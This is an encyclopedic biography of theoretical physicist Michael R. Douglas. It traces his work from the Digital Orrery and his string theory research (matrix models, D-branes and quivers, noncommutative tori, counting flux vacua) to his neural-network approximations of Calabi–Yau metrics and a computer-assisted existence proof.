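# Michael R. Douglas: from string theory to AI and mathematics

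## Education and career, from Harvard to Wall Street and back

Michael R. Douglas (born 1961) is an American theoretical physicist. Until about 2012 he worked mainly on string theory, a proposed theory of all forces and particles in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings and space has extra dimensions. He then spent eight years at Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models. He now works on machine learning and on artificial intelligence (AI) for mathematics at Harvard University's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA).

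Douglas's move from string theory to AI was less abrupt than his list of employers suggests. He helped build a computer as a graduate student, spent part of a year in an AI laboratory as a young professor, and by his own account has followed AI since the 1980s. String theorists also have reasons to care what computers can do. The theory uses curved spaces whose exact geometry probably has no explicit formula, and it appears to have so many solutions that Douglas began studying them statistically.

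### Caltech and the Digital Orrery

Douglas received a bachelor's degree in physics from Harvard in 1983 and a PhD from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1988. His adviser at Caltech was John Schwarz, one of the founders of string theory. In 1984 Schwarz and Michael Green showed that a mathematical inconsistency cancels out in certain string theories. String theory, which had only a handful of followers, quickly became a main line of theoretical physics, a change physicists call the first superstring revolution. Douglas's thesis, which he later discussed on the podcast The Thesis Review, was titled "G/H Conformal Field Theory". A conformal field theory is a quantum theory that looks the same at every scale. String theorists use two-dimensional ones to describe the surface that a string sweeps out as it moves. G/H refers to a way of building these theories from a group of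 symmetries G and a smaller group H inside it.

But Caltech was a frustrating place to do this. Douglas recalled in a 2020 lecture at MIT, *How will we do mathematics in 2030?*, that much of the progress happened elsewhere and that news of it came by mail, in a box of paper preprints about once a month. The students read them, worked out what to ask next and started on the problems, only to find many of the same questions already answered in the next box. Douglas told the story to make a point about technology. By the second superstring revolution, in the 1990s, physicists were posting their papers to an online archive that anyone with a connection could read the same evening. One of the leaders of that revolution, Ashoke Sen, worked in India.

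At Caltech, Douglas studied computation as well as physics with John Hopfield, Richard Feynman and Gerald Jay Sussman, according to *Michael R. Douglas*, the profile on Harvard CMSA's website. Hopfield had recently described a network of simple artificial neurons, a forerunner of today's neural networks, that recalls a memory in the way a physical system settles into a state of low energy. Feynman was teaching a course on the physics of computation. Sussman was a computer scientist who also worked in astronomy, and a January 1984 notice, Finlayson's *Sussman's talk on the "Digital Orrery"*, lists him under both Caltech's theoretical astrophysics group and MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

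Douglas worked with Sussman to build the Digital Orrery, a special-purpose computer for following the planets over very long times, named after the clockwork model of the solar system. *A Digital Orrery* (Applegate, Douglas and colleagues, 1985) explained what the team wanted to study with it. Pluto at its closest to the sun comes inside Neptune's orbit, so unless something keeps the two apart, they must eventually pass close to each other, which would wreck Pluto's orbit. An earlier calculation, covering 120,000 years, had found that Pluto is protected because it goes round the sun twice for every three circuits of Neptune. Nobody knew whether that arrangement could last for the age of the solar system. The team also hoped to explain the gaps in the asteroid belt, which fall where an asteroid's period would be in a simple ratio to Jupiter's. The astronomer Jack Wisdom had argued that motion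 in these gaps is chaotic, but he had relied on an approximate theory that needed checking.

Answering questions like these requires simulating the planets' motion in short time steps and calculating the pull of each body on every other at each step. For N bodies, an ordinary computer needs time proportional to N² per step. The Orrery had ten small "planet computers" joined in a ring, each responsible for one body. In each cycle, a planet computer passed a mass and position to its neighbor, received another from the other side, and added that body's pull to the running total for its own planet. Every total was complete after N − 1 cycles, so the time per step grew only in proportion to N. The machine took up about a cubic foot, drew 150 watts and did about ten million arithmetic operations a second. An ordinary small computer, such as an IBM PC, started it.

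For *The outer solar system for 200 million years* (1986), the team, which now included Wisdom, used the Orrery to follow the five outer planets for more than 100 million years into the future and as far into the past. Pluto's orbit stayed stable throughout. Applegate, Douglas and colleagues also found that two almost identical starting positions would drift apart at a rate below 10^−6.8 per year, so the gap between them would take more than six million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). This limit did not rule out slower chaos, which Sussman and Wisdom found in the next long run, without Douglas. Their paper, *Numerical Evidence that the Motion of Pluto is Chaotic* (1988), extended the calculation to 845 million years and showed that the gap grows by a factor of e about every 20 million years. The Orrery has since been retired to the Smithsonian Institution, according to MIT CSAIL,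 the university's computer science and AI laboratory.

### Rutgers and Paris

After a postdoctoral year at the University of Chicago, Douglas went to Rutgers University in New Jersey in 1989 with Dan Friedan and Steve Shenker to help start its New High Energy Theory Center. Rutgers made him an assistant professor in 1990, but he spent the first year away, visiting the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and the AI Laboratory at MIT, where Sussman worked. So he had kept his interest in computing after the Orrery, though string theory would take up most of his next two decades. He became an associate professor in 1995.

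Douglas did nearly all the work he is known for among physicists at Rutgers or just before he arrived there. It ranges from early formulations of string theory that did not rely on the approximation that forces are weak to the statistics of the theory's possible solutions. Much of it belongs to the second superstring revolution, in which physicists came to see the several known string theories as different descriptions of a single theory.

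In 1997 Douglas took a permanent post at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a small, distinguished research institute outside Paris, and held it for a year. *Michael Douglas*, a profile from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, describes the year as a break from Rutgers "to try out a permanent position". He returned to Rutgers in 1998 and became director of the center there in 2000. That year he also received Tel Aviv University's Sackler Prize for his work in theoretical physics and a visiting chair at IHES named after the physicist Louis Michel.

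The published profiles disagree about some of these dates, though the differences don't change the order of events. Harvard CMSA gives 2007 as the end of the directorship, while ICTP gives 2008. IAS's *Michael Douglas*, the record of a visit to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gives 1991 as the start of the Rutgers professorship. It also dates the IHES visiting post from 1999 to 2011, while other accounts date it from 2000 to 2008.

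### Stony Brook and Renaissance

In 2008 Douglas moved to Stony Brook University on Long Island as the first permanent member of the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics, which James and Marilyn Simons had funded with a gift in 2007. According to Stony Brook University's *Simons Center for Geometry and Physics*, the director, the mathematician John Morgan, was not due until September 2009, and the building not until September 2010. The center planned to have six permanent members besides the director, a dozen researchers on three-year posts and a steady stream of visitors, in a building connected to both the physics and mathematics departments.

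Calabi–Yau manifolds show why it is useful for geometers and string theorists to work together. String theorists use these special curved spaces as the shape of the six extra dimensions, and that shape helps determine which particles and forces an observer would find. Mathematicians were already studying the spaces for other reasons when physicists' calculations suggested new theorems about them. Douglas worked on both sides of that exchange. The workshops he organized at the center included "String Theory for Mathematicians". The Simons Center for Geometry and Physics' *Michael R. Douglas* lists an editorship at *Communications in Mathematical Physics* and a 2012 fellowship of the American Mathematical Society.

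That year he also left for Renaissance Technologies, the firm that had made the fortune of Jim Simons, a geometer turned investor. According to the Simons Foundation's *Science Lives* (2012), Simons recruited mathematicians and data modelers from Stony Brook and from his earlier days at IDA, a defense research institute, and by 1988 he had decided to let mathematical models make all of the firm's trades. By 2012 the firm managed roughly $20 billion. Simons had retired as chief executive three years before Douglas arrived but still chaired the board.

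The public record includes the dates of Douglas's move to Wall Street and his return to academic life in 2020, but not his reasons for either. The move to Wall Street was a familiar one, since Simons had hired from Stony Brook from the beginning.

In *Large Language Models* (2023), a review for mathematicians and physicists, Douglas credited his eight years in quantitative finance with giving him considerable hands-on experience of machine learning. Machine learning means fitting a flexible function, often a neural network, to data or to an equation by adjusting many numerical parameters. One example in the review is teaching a computer to tell whether a picture shows a cat. One collects pictures labeled with the right answers, chooses a very general function that turns a picture into a probability, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and changes the parameters little by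 little to reduce the error, without ever writing down rules for what cats look like. The function is then judged by how well it does on pictures that were not used in the fitting.

In the same passage Douglas wrote that he had followed AI "fairly closely since the 80's and in detail since 2016". He did not explain the second date, but his closer interest may well have been prompted by that year's match in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the 2020 lecture he called computer Go a field he had followed, and he cited a search method from about 2006 as the step that made AlphaGo possible ten years later. He began following AI in detail in the middle of his Renaissance years, well before he returned to a university.

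Douglas's break with universities was incomplete. According to ICTP, he left academia in 2012, but the host of the MIT lecture introduced him as a current professor at Stony Brook and a current researcher at Renaissance. The 2023 review lists a Stony Brook address for him alongside the Harvard one, and Stony Brook's AI website has a profile of him. From 2013 to 2021 he also led the Friends of IHES, an American charity that raises money for the French institute. In 2021 the charity announced that Marilyn and Jim Simons would succeed him. Their foundation had given the institute €25 million over two decades and had just pledged another €25 million.

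### Harvard

Douglas began to speak in public about AI and mathematics while still at the fund. Between 2019 and 2021 he gave the same talk at 30 departments and laboratories. It shared its title with the MIT lecture and ended with a set of predictions. His February 2020 talk at CMSA mattered most for his career. Five years later, in *AI in math and theoretical physics*, Douglas (2025) told a Harvard audience that "ST Yau was very enthusiastic and this is one reason I am here", referring to Shing-Tung Yau, the Harvard geometer and the Yau of "Calabi–Yau". He did not name the other reasons, and no fuller explanation of the move is on record.

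A good part of the talk concerned proof assistants, software in which people write definitions and proofs as code and the computer checks each logical step. At MIT Douglas showed the fundamental theorem of algebra written in one called Lean. The theorem is that every polynomial equation of positive degree has a solution in the complex numbers. Its statement in Lean is fairly easy to read, but the proof is not. Douglas sympathized with anyone in the room who could not match it to the textbook version, and said he knew the steep learning curve from trying to write such proofs himself. He told the same audience that he was no mathematician and that most of his papers were not rigorous, but he had a practical reason for his interest in proof assistants. If researchers are going to search for results by computer and build on what they find, he argued, they need a way to state each result exactly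 to the computer and a way to know that it is correct.

The Thesis Review introduced Douglas as a visiting scholar at Harvard; he is now a senior research scientist at CMSA. In May 2022, IHES held *Mike Fest*, a conference for his 60th birthday that covered his newer subject as well as his older ones. Speakers on the program included Schwarz and Shenker, from his string theory years, as well as Christian Szegedy of Google Research and Josef Urban, who both work on getting computers to prove theorems.

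In August 2025 Harvard CMSA announced that Douglas would be a principal investigator in the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, a group of 17 researchers led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford University. The collaboration uses mathematics and physics to find out why machine learning works, whereas in much of his recent research Douglas studies what machine learning can do for those fields. Engineers can build large neural networks without being able to explain how they arrive at their answers, and the members propose to study these networks as physicists study other complicated physical systems. Simons Foundation terms allow up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. The members also include the string theorists Miranda Cheng, James Halverson, Alexander Maloney and Eva Silverstein.

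## String theory: matrix models, D-branes, noncommutative geometry and the landscape

When Douglas finished his doctorate in 1988, string theorists could calculate approximately, but they had no complete definition of the theory they were approximating. How readily strings split and join depends on a number called the string coupling. If it is small, a physicist can start with strings that barely interact and add corrections one at a time. But the corrections eventually grow, and some effects never appear in them. Douglas spent much of the next decade looking for ways around these limits. His later work on the landscape dealt with a different problem, that string theory seemed to have far too many solutions.

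### Matrix models

A moving particle traces out a line, and a moving string sweeps out a surface. Physicists find the probability of a quantum process by adding up contributions from every way it could happen, so string theorists add up surfaces. If a string splits and the pieces rejoin, the surface has a hole through it, like a doughnut, which mathematicians describe as a sphere with a handle. Each extra handle brings another factor of the coupling squared, so string theorists organize the usual corrections by the number of handles.

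One way to do the sum is to build every surface out of small equilateral triangles and count the ways of gluing them together. As Di Francesco, Ginsparg and Zinn-Justin (1993), in *2D Gravity and Random Matrices*, explain, the gluing pattern contains all the information about shape. Six triangles around a corner lie flat, fewer make a peak and more make a saddle. An integral over all N × N Hermitian matrices M does the counting:

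e^Z = ∫ dM exp(−½ tr M² + (g/√N) tr M³)

Here tr means the sum of the diagonal entries, and g is an adjustable number. Expanding in powers of g produces one factor of tr M³ for each power. Physicists draw each factor as a junction of three lines, and integrating joins the lines in pairs in every possible way. Since a matrix entry has a row and a column, each line is a ribbon with two edges, and the ribbons join up into a surface. Drawing a triangle around each junction tiles the surface, so the terms with n powers of g count surfaces made of n triangles.

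The size of the matrices keeps track of the handles. After a change of scale, each junction contributes a factor of N, each ribbon 1/N and each closed loop N. By Euler's formula, junctions minus ribbons plus loops equals 2 − 2h for a surface with h handles, so

Z = N²Z₀ + Z₁ + N⁻²Z₂ + …

where Z₀ counts spheres, Z₁ counts doughnuts, and so on. If N goes to infinity while g stays fixed, only the spheres matter. Theorists had solved that case in 1978.

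A smooth surface also requires infinitely many triangles, each shrunk to zero size. This happens as g approaches a critical value g_c, where the sums diverge. The sums for surfaces with more handles diverge faster. In the simplest model, Z_h grows like (g_c − g)^(5(1 − h)/2), so each extra handle divides a surface's contribution by N² but multiplies it by (g_c − g)^(−5/2). In the double-scaling limit, N goes to infinity and g approaches g_c together, with N(g_c − g)^(5/4) held fixed. These two factors then balance, so surfaces with any number of handles contribute. The fixed number is the inverse of the string coupling. The sum over all numbers of handles then follows from an ordinary differential equation, without computing each term separately.

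Three groups found this independently in the fall of 1989: Edouard Brézin and Vladimir Kazakov, David Gross and Alexander Migdal, and Douglas and Shenker, whose paper was "Strings in less than one dimension". Physics Today reported this the following April in *Models of String Theory and 2-D Quantum Gravity Are Solved Exactly*. The three groups had the first nontrivial exact solutions of any string theory. In a follow-up, *Strings in Less Than One-dimension and the Generalized Hierarchies* (1990), Douglas found the equations for a whole family of models with matter on the surface, one for each suitable pair of integers p and q. These equations generalize the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water.

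These were toy theories, though. The method works only for strings in a space of at most one dimension, and it was hard to extend to supersymmetric strings, the kind that might describe the real world. Even where it works, the corrections grow like (2k)! and, in the most interesting models, all have the same sign, so the series does not determine a unique answer. Di Francesco and colleagues reported a conjecture that in such cases the matrix model does not define the sum beyond the series, and called the development "at least a half-step in the correct direction". Shenker argued that this growth rate should be common to all string theories and that it indicated missing effects of size e^(−1/coupling), much larger than their counterparts in ordinary quantum field theory. Physicists later traced such effects to D-branes.

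### D-branes and quivers

A D-brane is a surface on which open strings can end, and is itself a physical object that can move. If N D-branes lie on top of one another, a string can start and end on any of them, so its states form an N × N matrix. Some of these states behave as gauge fields, which generalize the electromagnetic field, with the symmetry group U(N) of N × N unitary matrices. Others describe where the branes are, so matrices returned to string theory, this time as positions.

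In *D-branes, Quivers, and ALE Instantons* (1996), Douglas and Moore worked out how branes behave at a sharp point of space. The simplest example starts with four flat dimensions, described by two complex numbers (z₁, z₂), and treats (z₁, z₂) and (−z₁, −z₂) as the same point. The result looks like ordinary space away from the origin, but the origin becomes like the tip of a cone, called a twofold orbifold point.

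Any string state on this space must stay the same under the reflection that turns (z₁, z₂) into (−z₁, −z₂). The reflection may also attach a sign to each brane. A gauge field from a string between two branes is multiplied by both branes' signs, so it is allowed only if they match. If v₀ of the branes have a plus sign and v₁ have a minus sign, this reduces the gauge symmetry from U(v₀ + v₁) to U(v₀) × U(v₁). The fields that describe positions along z₁ and z₂ get an extra minus sign because the reflection reverses those directions, so they are allowed only for strings between a plus brane and a minus brane.

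The result can be drawn as two dots, labeled U(v₀) and U(v₁), with two arrows in each direction between them. Each dot is a gauge group, and each arrow is a matter field charged under both groups. The arrows come in twos because there are two complex directions. Mathematicians call such a diagram a quiver, and Douglas and Moore adopted the term. For an n-fold point with n greater than two, the quiver is a ring of n dots, with one arrow each way between neighbors.

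The original geometry can be recovered from this diagram. With one brane of each sign, which together make a single brane and its mirror image, the lowest-energy values of the matter fields form the cone in which the brane can move. String theory also has fields that smooth out the cone's tip by replacing it with a small sphere. Douglas and Moore showed that these fields enter the gauge theory as constants in the equations for the lowest energy, and that turning them on changes the solutions from the sharp cone to the smooth space. When they added a second set of branes with four more dimensions, they recovered exactly a construction that the mathematicians Peter Kronheimer and Hiraku Nakajima had found for instantons, which are localized solutions of the gauge field equations. The mathematicians had not used strings, so the agreement was good evidence that the physical reasoning was right.

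Quiver gauge theories became a standard tool, and physicists and mathematicians were still studying them on the same spaces nearly two decades later, for example in *N=2 quiver gauge theories on A-type ALE spaces* (2014). Douglas also helped develop a more abstract description of D-branes, which the review *D-Branes on Calabi-Yau Manifolds* (2004) connects to the quivers. This description treats D-branes as objects in a derived category, which is built from sequences of simpler objects and the maps between them. Strings from one brane to another correspond to maps between the corresponding objects in the derived category.

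### Coordinates that do not commute

In 1996 Shenker and three other physicists proposed that M theory, the single theory thought to underlie the different string theories, could be defined as the mechanics of very large matrices. The matrices again stand for positions. They give ordinary, sharply defined coordinates only when they commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference.

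Douglas took this up during the year at IHES with Alain Connes, the founder of noncommutative geometry, and Albert Schwarz, a mathematician (not John Schwarz, the thesis adviser). In *Noncommutative Geometry and Matrix Theory* (1998), they set out to describe a world in which two directions curl up into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Going once around a circle leads back to the same place, so shifting the position matrix X by the circle's length must change only the description: X + length = UXU⁻¹ for some operator U. No finite matrix can satisfy this, because the two sides would have different traces, so X must be infinite. A torus has two circles, so it needs two such operators, U and V.

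Earlier work had assumed that U and V commute. Connes and colleagues noticed that the equations demand less than that. The combination UVU⁻¹V⁻¹ has to commute with all the position matrices, and the natural way to arrange this is to make it a plain number. This gives the rule

UV = e^(2πiθ) VU

with θ free to take any value. At θ = 0 the two operators commute and the torus is an ordinary one. At θ = ½ the factor is −1, and a small example of the rule is easy to write down. Let U change the sign of the second entry in a pair of numbers, and let V swap the two entries. Starting from (a, b), V followed by U gives (b, −a), while U followed by V gives (−b, a), which is the same answer with the opposite sign.

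On an ordinary torus with angles x and y, U and V are the functions e^(ix) and e^(iy), and every other function is a combination of their powers. The noncommutative torus keeps those combinations but uses the new rule to multiply them. In effect x and y no longer commute, so they cannot both have exact values at once, like a particle's position and momentum. The space has no points in the usual sense, so mathematicians study its geometry through the algebra of functions instead.

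Connes and colleagues argued that a background field produces θ. M theory has a field with three indices that acts on membranes much as the electromagnetic potential acts on charged particles, and a constant value of this field along the torus gives the noncommutative rule. Similarly, the two coordinates of an electron confined to a plane stop commuting in a very strong magnetic field. In Connes's mathematics, certain different values of θ give equivalent theories, and physicists already knew of equivalences, called T-dualities, between strings on tori of different sizes. As a test of the proposal, they compared the two sets of equivalences and found that they matched, as did the masses of the states they could calculate.

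All this relied on a conjecture, the matrix proposal for M theory. Within days Douglas and Christopher Hull posted a companion paper, *D-branes and the Noncommutative Torus*, which obtained the same gauge theories more directly, from D-branes in string theory. Other physicists quickly took up the subject. One of them wrote *Non commutative geometry for outsiders; an elementary introduction to motivations and tools* in 1998 at the suggestion of Leonard Susskind, one of the four physicists who made the matrix proposal. In 1999 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out how to translate the noncommutative description into the ordinary one.

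### Counting vacua

Even a full definition of string theory might not determine which of its solutions describes our world. The review *Physics of String Flux Compactifications* (2007) points out that the Standard Model of particle physics has 19 adjustable numbers, while string theory has none. Each of the 19 has to come from the particular solution, or vacuum, and above all from the size and shape of the extra dimensions. If nothing fixes that size and shape, they can drift, which would produce long-range forces that nobody has observed. Physicists found that they could fix the shape with fluxes, a kind of magnetic field that passes through the holes in a Calabi–Yau manifold. The amount of flux through each hole must be a whole number, and every choice of whole numbers can give a different vacuum.

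The often-quoted total of 10^500 vacua comes from a rule of thumb that the mathematical physicist Urs Schreiber has explained in an online forum. The rule assumes that each flux can take about ten values, because larger ones require too much energy, and that the manifold has 500 independent places to put fluxes. Multiplying the choices gives 10^500. This count is rough because the fluxes share one overall limit, so a large value for one leaves less for the others, and because 500 is only a typical number for such a manifold.

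Douglas wanted something better founded. Ashok and Douglas (2003), in *Counting Flux Vacua*, replaced the count of whole-number points in a region with the volume of the region. (A circle of radius 10 has an area of about 314 and contains 317 points with whole-number coordinates.) Their estimate for the number of supersymmetric vacua, which are the easiest kind to handle, was

(2πL)^K / (π^(n+1) K!) × ∫ det(−R − ω)

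L is the flux budget, K the number of places for flux and n the number of parameters that describe the manifold's shape. The integral runs over all the shapes and values of the string coupling, and R and ω measure the curvature and volume of that space. So vacua are spread fairly evenly over the possible shapes, except where the space is strongly curved. The total grows as L^K, as Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski had suggested in 2000 with a less rigorous argument, but the K! in the denominator reduces it.

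Ashok and Douglas noted that their formula gives only a lower bound on the number of vacua, because it counts some as +1 and others as −1. They also noted that it fails when K is much larger than L, where it predicts almost no vacua. The following year, *On the Explicit Construction and Statistics of Calabi-Yau Flux Vacua* tested the formula numerically. The computed distribution moved closer to the predicted curve as the allowed range of fluxes grew from ±20 to ±60.

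In *The statistics of string/M theory vacua*, Douglas (2003) argued for counting vacua, even though only one of them is ours, first for the practical reason that constructing and analyzing even a few took months of work. Many physicists hoped for a principle that would single out the right vacuum, but Douglas thought there might be no such principle. He compared them to people living on an electron in a fluorine atom, who might discover the Schrödinger equation, find that it allows about a hundred kinds of atom, and then spend a long time looking for a "fluorine selection principle" that does not exist.

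The other reason was that counting vacua could show whether string theory makes predictions at all. Douglas estimated that measurements of the Standard Model and the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, narrow the possible values of the constants to about one part in 10^238. Suppose that 10^1000 vacua had the right particles and forces, with their constants spread evenly. Then about 10^762 of them would fit those measurements, and the theory would probably predict nothing. If the number of such vacua were far below 10^238, even one good match would be remarkable. Some colleagues called the approach defeatist, but it offers a numerical way to assess the complaint that string theory makes no predictions.

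### The difficulty of finding one vacuum

The cosmological constant is about 10^−120 in the natural units of quantum gravity. In Bousso and Polchinski's model, each vacuum starts with a large negative energy, and the fluxes add positive amounts to it. With enough vacua, some combination of fluxes should cancel the negative energy almost exactly. Statistical arguments can show that such a vacuum is likely to exist without identifying it.

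*Computational complexity of the landscape I* (2006), by Frederik Denef and Douglas, examines how hard it would be to find a vacuum with a cosmological constant small enough to match observation. The two had come to suspect that this would be difficult during a computer search for flux vacua. The paper starts with a simpler model in which each of N fields can settle at either of two energies, giving 2^N vacua. A computer that checks a billion vacua a second would need about two weeks to check them all for N = 50. For N = 400, roughly the smallest N at which one would expect a small enough cosmological constant, it would need 10^104 years.

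A cleverer method might do better, but the task closely resembles a hard problem called subset sum, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, in the list 3, 5, 11, 14 and 20, the numbers 5, 11 and 14 add up to 30. An answer is easy to check, but finding one in a long list may mean trying an enormous number of combinations, and no known method avoids this in every case. Subset sum is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

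Denef and Douglas proved that finding the right vacuum in Bousso and Polchinski's model is as hard as a version of subset sum. They set up the model so that each flux could only be 0 or ±1 and would add either nothing or one number from the subset sum problem's list. Any general method for finding the right vacuum would then solve subset sum. Gradual improvement also fails, because once the total energy is smaller than the effect of changing a single flux by one unit, every such change makes the result worse, and the search gets stuck very far from 10^−120.

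They concluded that physicists might one day have convincing evidence that some vacuum of string theory describes our universe and still be unable to find that vacuum. They also asked how the universe managed to reach it, apparently within seconds of the end of inflation, the early burst of rapid expansion.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, as Denef and Douglas said, and the vacua of string theory may not be the worst case. *Fast optimization algorithms and the cosmological constant* (2017) calls the physical significance of their result "not immediately clear" and describes search methods that do far better than checking every vacuum. One of them found a cosmological constant of about 10^−120 in a randomly generated version of the two-energy model with a billion fields. This is consistent with NP-completeness, because a model that large has so many suitable vacua that a good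 method need not find any particular one. Finding the vacuum that also has the right particles and forces is harder, and the 2017 result does not show that anyone could do it.

### Objections to the landscape

Critics of the landscape complain that there is no agreed way to weight the vacua. If most vacua have some property, we can expect ours to have it only if each vacuum is equally likely to be ours, and nobody knows whether this is so. In some theories of the early universe, every vacuum occurs infinitely often, and the relative frequencies depend on how one counts. Douglas accepted part of this criticism from the start and insisted that the counts were not probabilities. He wrote that even if our vacuum turned out to be very improbable, that would not be evidence against string theory. It would have to be missing from the list or have probability zero. This position is consistent, but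 it means that physicists can use a survey of vacua only to rule things out, not to determine what is likely. *Computational complexity of the landscape II* (2017), a long-promised sequel by Denef, Douglas and two colleagues, proposed weighting vacua by how much computation it takes to reach them. Physicists have not settled on this or any other weighting.

Other doubts concern the vacua themselves. The best-known construction of a vacuum with positive energy, which our universe seems to require, dates from 2003 and has three stages. Fluxes fix the shape of the extra dimensions, quantum effects fix their size and leave the energy negative, and a further ingredient, such as a brane of opposite charge, raises the energy above zero. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a persistent critic of string theory, wrote in *Rube Goldberg's Instruction Manual* that such constructions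 are "exceedingly complex and ugly", and noted that Susskind had called them Rube Goldberg machines. A more serious worry is that each stage uses approximations, and corrections left out of one stage could undo another. In 2006 Denef and Douglas wrote that worked examples had confirmed the first two stages, but they called the last only "plausible".

In 2018 Cumrun Vafa and three colleagues went further and conjectured that string theory has no long-lived vacua with positive energy. They proposed that wherever the energy is positive, it slopes too steeply for the universe to settle. The energy that astronomers take for a cosmological constant would then be slowly changing. The conjecture would not affect Ashok and Douglas's formula, because supersymmetric vacua never have positive energy. But it would rule out the vacua that might describe our universe, which are the ones that made the landscape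 interesting.

Neither side has proved its case. In 2024 Liam McAllister and colleagues published explicit examples of the 2003 recipe, with particular manifolds and fluxes, in which all three stages work to a first approximation. They called these vacua candidates and left open whether they survive the remaining corrections. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported hints that dark energy is weakening. That would fit Vafa's side better, but the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery.

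## Research with machine learning and proof assistants

### Metrics on Calabi–Yau manifolds

A metric is the rule that gives the distance between nearby points of a space. In the 1970s Shing-Tung Yau proved that every Calabi–Yau manifold has a Ricci-flat metric, one that satisfies Einstein's equation for empty space. Nobody has found a formula for this metric on the manifolds string theorists usually study, and most experts believe no such formula exists. This is a problem for string theorists because the particle masses an observer would measure depend on the metric.

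Douglas, Lakshminarasimhan and Qi (2020), in *Numerical Calabi-Yau metrics from holomorphic networks*, approximated the metric with a neural network. Their test cases were quintics, spaces defined by a degree-five equation in five complex coordinates, such as

z₁⁵ + z₂⁵ + z₃⁵ + z₄⁵ + z₅⁵ = 0

The problem is manageable because the whole metric comes from differentiating a single function K twice, and Einstein's equation reduces to a condition on volumes. The manifold's defining equation gives one measure of volume, and the metric gives another. If their ratio η equals 1 everywhere, the metric is Ricci-flat. The team therefore used a network to represent K and adjusted its parameters to minimize the average of (η − 1)² over a large set of random points. They picked the points by drawing random lines through the surrounding space, each of which meets the quintic five times.

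Earlier researchers had mostly built K from a polynomial and fitted every coefficient. At degree eight this takes 245,025 numbers, so they usually kept to very symmetric manifolds, where most of the coefficients are zero or equal. Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of its inputs and squares them. Squaring doubles the degree, so a few layers produce a high-degree polynomial from relatively few parameters. On the more symmetric quintics, a network with 11,620 parameters was about as accurate as a full degree-eight fit should be. Quintics with no symmetry needed larger networks, but the team reached a mean error of about 0.001 on them, roughly 100 times better than a 2008 calculation. The error grew for manifolds that were close to having a sharp point. In March 2025 Douglas reported that his group and others had metrics on general Calabi–Yau manifolds with better than 1% accuracy.

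These figures measure how closely the network satisfies the equation at the sampled points, not how far the computed metric is from the true one.

### A seven-dimensional space

M theory has eleven dimensions, seven more than we observe, and physicists would like to use Ricci-flat spaces called G2 manifolds for the extra ones. Mathematicians know far fewer ways to build G2 manifolds than Calabi–Yau manifolds. Dominic Joyce and Spiro Karigiannis published a new method in 2021. One version combines a Calabi–Yau manifold and a circle into a seven-dimensional space, then glues each point to its mirror image. The result has sharp edges along copies of a three-dimensional space L, which consists of the Calabi–Yau manifold's real points. The edges can be smoothed if L has a harmonic 1-form that is nowhere zero. Such a form resembles a steady flow that has no sources or whirlpools and does not come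 to rest anywhere. Whether a harmonic 1-form is zero somewhere depends on the metric.

For *Harmonic 1-forms on real loci of Calabi-Yau manifolds*, Douglas, Platt and Qi (2024) trained one network to approximate the metric and a second to approximate the flow. They included two quintics as controls, since mathematical arguments had already ruled out a suitable flow on them. On another manifold, L was a circle combined with a sphere, and the computed flow ran around the circle at a nearly constant rate without stopping. In the 2025 talk, Douglas also credited a fourth collaborator, Barbosa, and said that they had found a numerical G2 metric. The paper claimed only one new conjectural example, with an approximate solution that was probably not good enough for a proof. *Nowhere-vanishing harmonic 1-forms on real loci...* (Chiu, Platt and Spicer, June 2026) constructed suitable flows by analysis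 and obtained compact G2 manifolds from them.

### From an approximate metric to an exact one

Douglas also said in the 2025 talk that his group was trying to prove that an exact metric lies near a particular approximate one. They succeeded in November 2026, in *A constructive computer-assisted existence proof for a Calabi–Yau metric* (Douglas, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats the Fermat quartic, which is defined by a degree-four equation in four complex coordinates. It is a simpler relative of the quintic, with four real dimensions instead of six. In place of the neural network, they fitted polynomials in high-precision arithmetic.

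The team first bounded the error everywhere, including between the sampled points. They used the quartic's symmetries to reduce the problem to a small region, covered this region with 113,357 cells, and computed a polynomial approximation on each cell with a guaranteed limit on the approximation error. They found that η differs from 1 by less than 5 × 10⁻²⁰ at every point.

But a metric can nearly satisfy the equation without being near an exact solution. The second step therefore bounded how much a small error in the equation could be magnified into an error in the metric. With that bound, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists nearby. The exact metric differs from the computed one by at most 1.553 × 10⁻⁴, measured relative to the computed metric. This is far larger than the first number, presumably because the argument has to allow for the worst case at every stage.

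Douglas and his coauthors never assume that an exact metric exists, so their work gives a new proof of Yau's theorem for this one manifold. According to the review *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification* (2026), the geometers Buttsworth and Hodgkinson used the same strategy to construct an unusual metric on the 12-dimensional sphere. But physicists still have no error bounds for the particle masses they compute from numerical metrics on the six-dimensional manifolds of string theory.

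### Mathematical data sets

Douglas and the mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee have also written about what they call mathematical data science, in which researchers use machine learning to study a large collection of mathematical objects of one kind, together with their computed properties, as a whole. One of their examples is a collection of elliptic curves, which are cubic equations such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime number p, one can count a curve's solutions modulo p and compare the number with its expected value. In 2022 Lee and three colleagues averaged these differences over thousands of similar curves and found that the averages rise and fall in waves as p increases. Number theorists had studied such curves for a century without noticing this, because the pattern does not show up in any single curve.

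### A quantum field in Lean

A pattern in data still needs a proof, and a computer-assisted proof depends on its code being correct. The proof for the Fermat quartic relies on programs that the team tested but did not prove correct. Proof assistants offer a stricter standard. Douglas's largest project with one concerned quantum field theory (QFT), the framework physicists use for particles and forces.

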